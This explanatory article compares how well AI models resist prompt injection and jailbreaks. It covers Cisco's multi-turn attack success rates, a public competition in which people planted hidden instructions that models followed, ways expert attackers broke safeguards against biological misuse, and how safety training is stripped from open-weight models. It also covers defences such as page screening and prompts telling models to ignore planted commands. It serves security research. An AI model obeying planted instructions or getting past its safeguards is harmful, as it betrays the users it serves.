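Cisco compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation, in which an attacker can reword a refused request or build up to it gradually. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates for some of the 15 models tested:

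| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer than Opus 4.6 in the first test and clearly less safe in the second. Only Amazon's three models were easier to exploit with a single message.

AISI's experts adapt too, and so do people who enter public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that 13 leading models would follow without the user noticing. Every model followed some of these instructions, though the average success rate was low. Nguyen and colleagues put the number of successes at over 8,000, or roughly 3% of attempts.

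Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the competition's main paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), so their companies are well placed to defend later models against the attacks that people found. This is good for users, but it makes the same attacks less informative as a test of those models.

FAR.AI's method falls between the two approaches. FAR.AI searched many combinations, some with expert guidance, but every component was already public. It therefore presents its standard as a minimum and warns that a model that meets it may still be insecure.

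### Capability or targeted defence

Comparing different defences on the same model avoids the confound. Davies says his team needed about five hours to break a model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to get the same model to help with other kinds of harm. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects. AISI adds that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because a company can block more requests without annoying its customers.

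Anthropic's browser tests also distinguish the model's own resistance to attack from the protection added by the software around it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards. With them, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, though a test of that size cannot rule out a true rate of up to about 2%. One safeguard checks each page for hidden instructions before the model reads it, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded less often against Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 5 (0.93%) than against Opus 5, although Opus 5 had done better on the Gray Swan benchmark.

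A few sentences of instructions can be an effective defence. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly told five models to ignore planted commands, and tested them on a set of tasks where attacks worked especially well. The attacks' average success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Qwen3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, had the lowest remaining rate, at 1.4%, so a model does not need to be very capable to benefit. The instructions also affected how many of their users' tasks the models completed. Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 percentage points fewer, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 points more.

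Niloy and Rahaman tried a similar reminder on two models, and success rates fell from 50% to 10% on one and from 45% to 5% on the other. They tested only 20 prompts per model and used the program that misread apostrophes, so these figures are much less reliable.

Other targeted defences were less effective. In INFUSE, two separate models that screen text for harmful content left the average attack success rate at about 44%. Their makers designed them to screen ordinary conversations, not commands hidden in files.

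The best evidence here that capability makes models harder to exploit comes from Cisco's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast. Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. This fits OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning can protect a model, although xAI may also have trained the two modes differently. Even with reasoning on, Grok was considerably easier to exploit than GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6.

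Most of the improvement in released systems is therefore better credited to targeted defence. Capability may also have contributed, but these comparisons cannot measure how much.

Models that anyone can download give another reason to separate capability from resistance to exploitation. AISI says that basic techniques can cheaply remove these models' trained tendency to refuse, and Davies reports that they are about 15 times easier to break than closed models. Panfilov's team removed the safety training from the models it used as attackers and found that their exam scores hardly changed. If refusing harmful requests were a product of intelligence, it should have been much harder to remove without making the models less intelligent. This argument applies less well to prompt injection, where a model that understands its situation better has a reason to ignore a stranger's instructions, because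 following them would harm the user it is trying to help.
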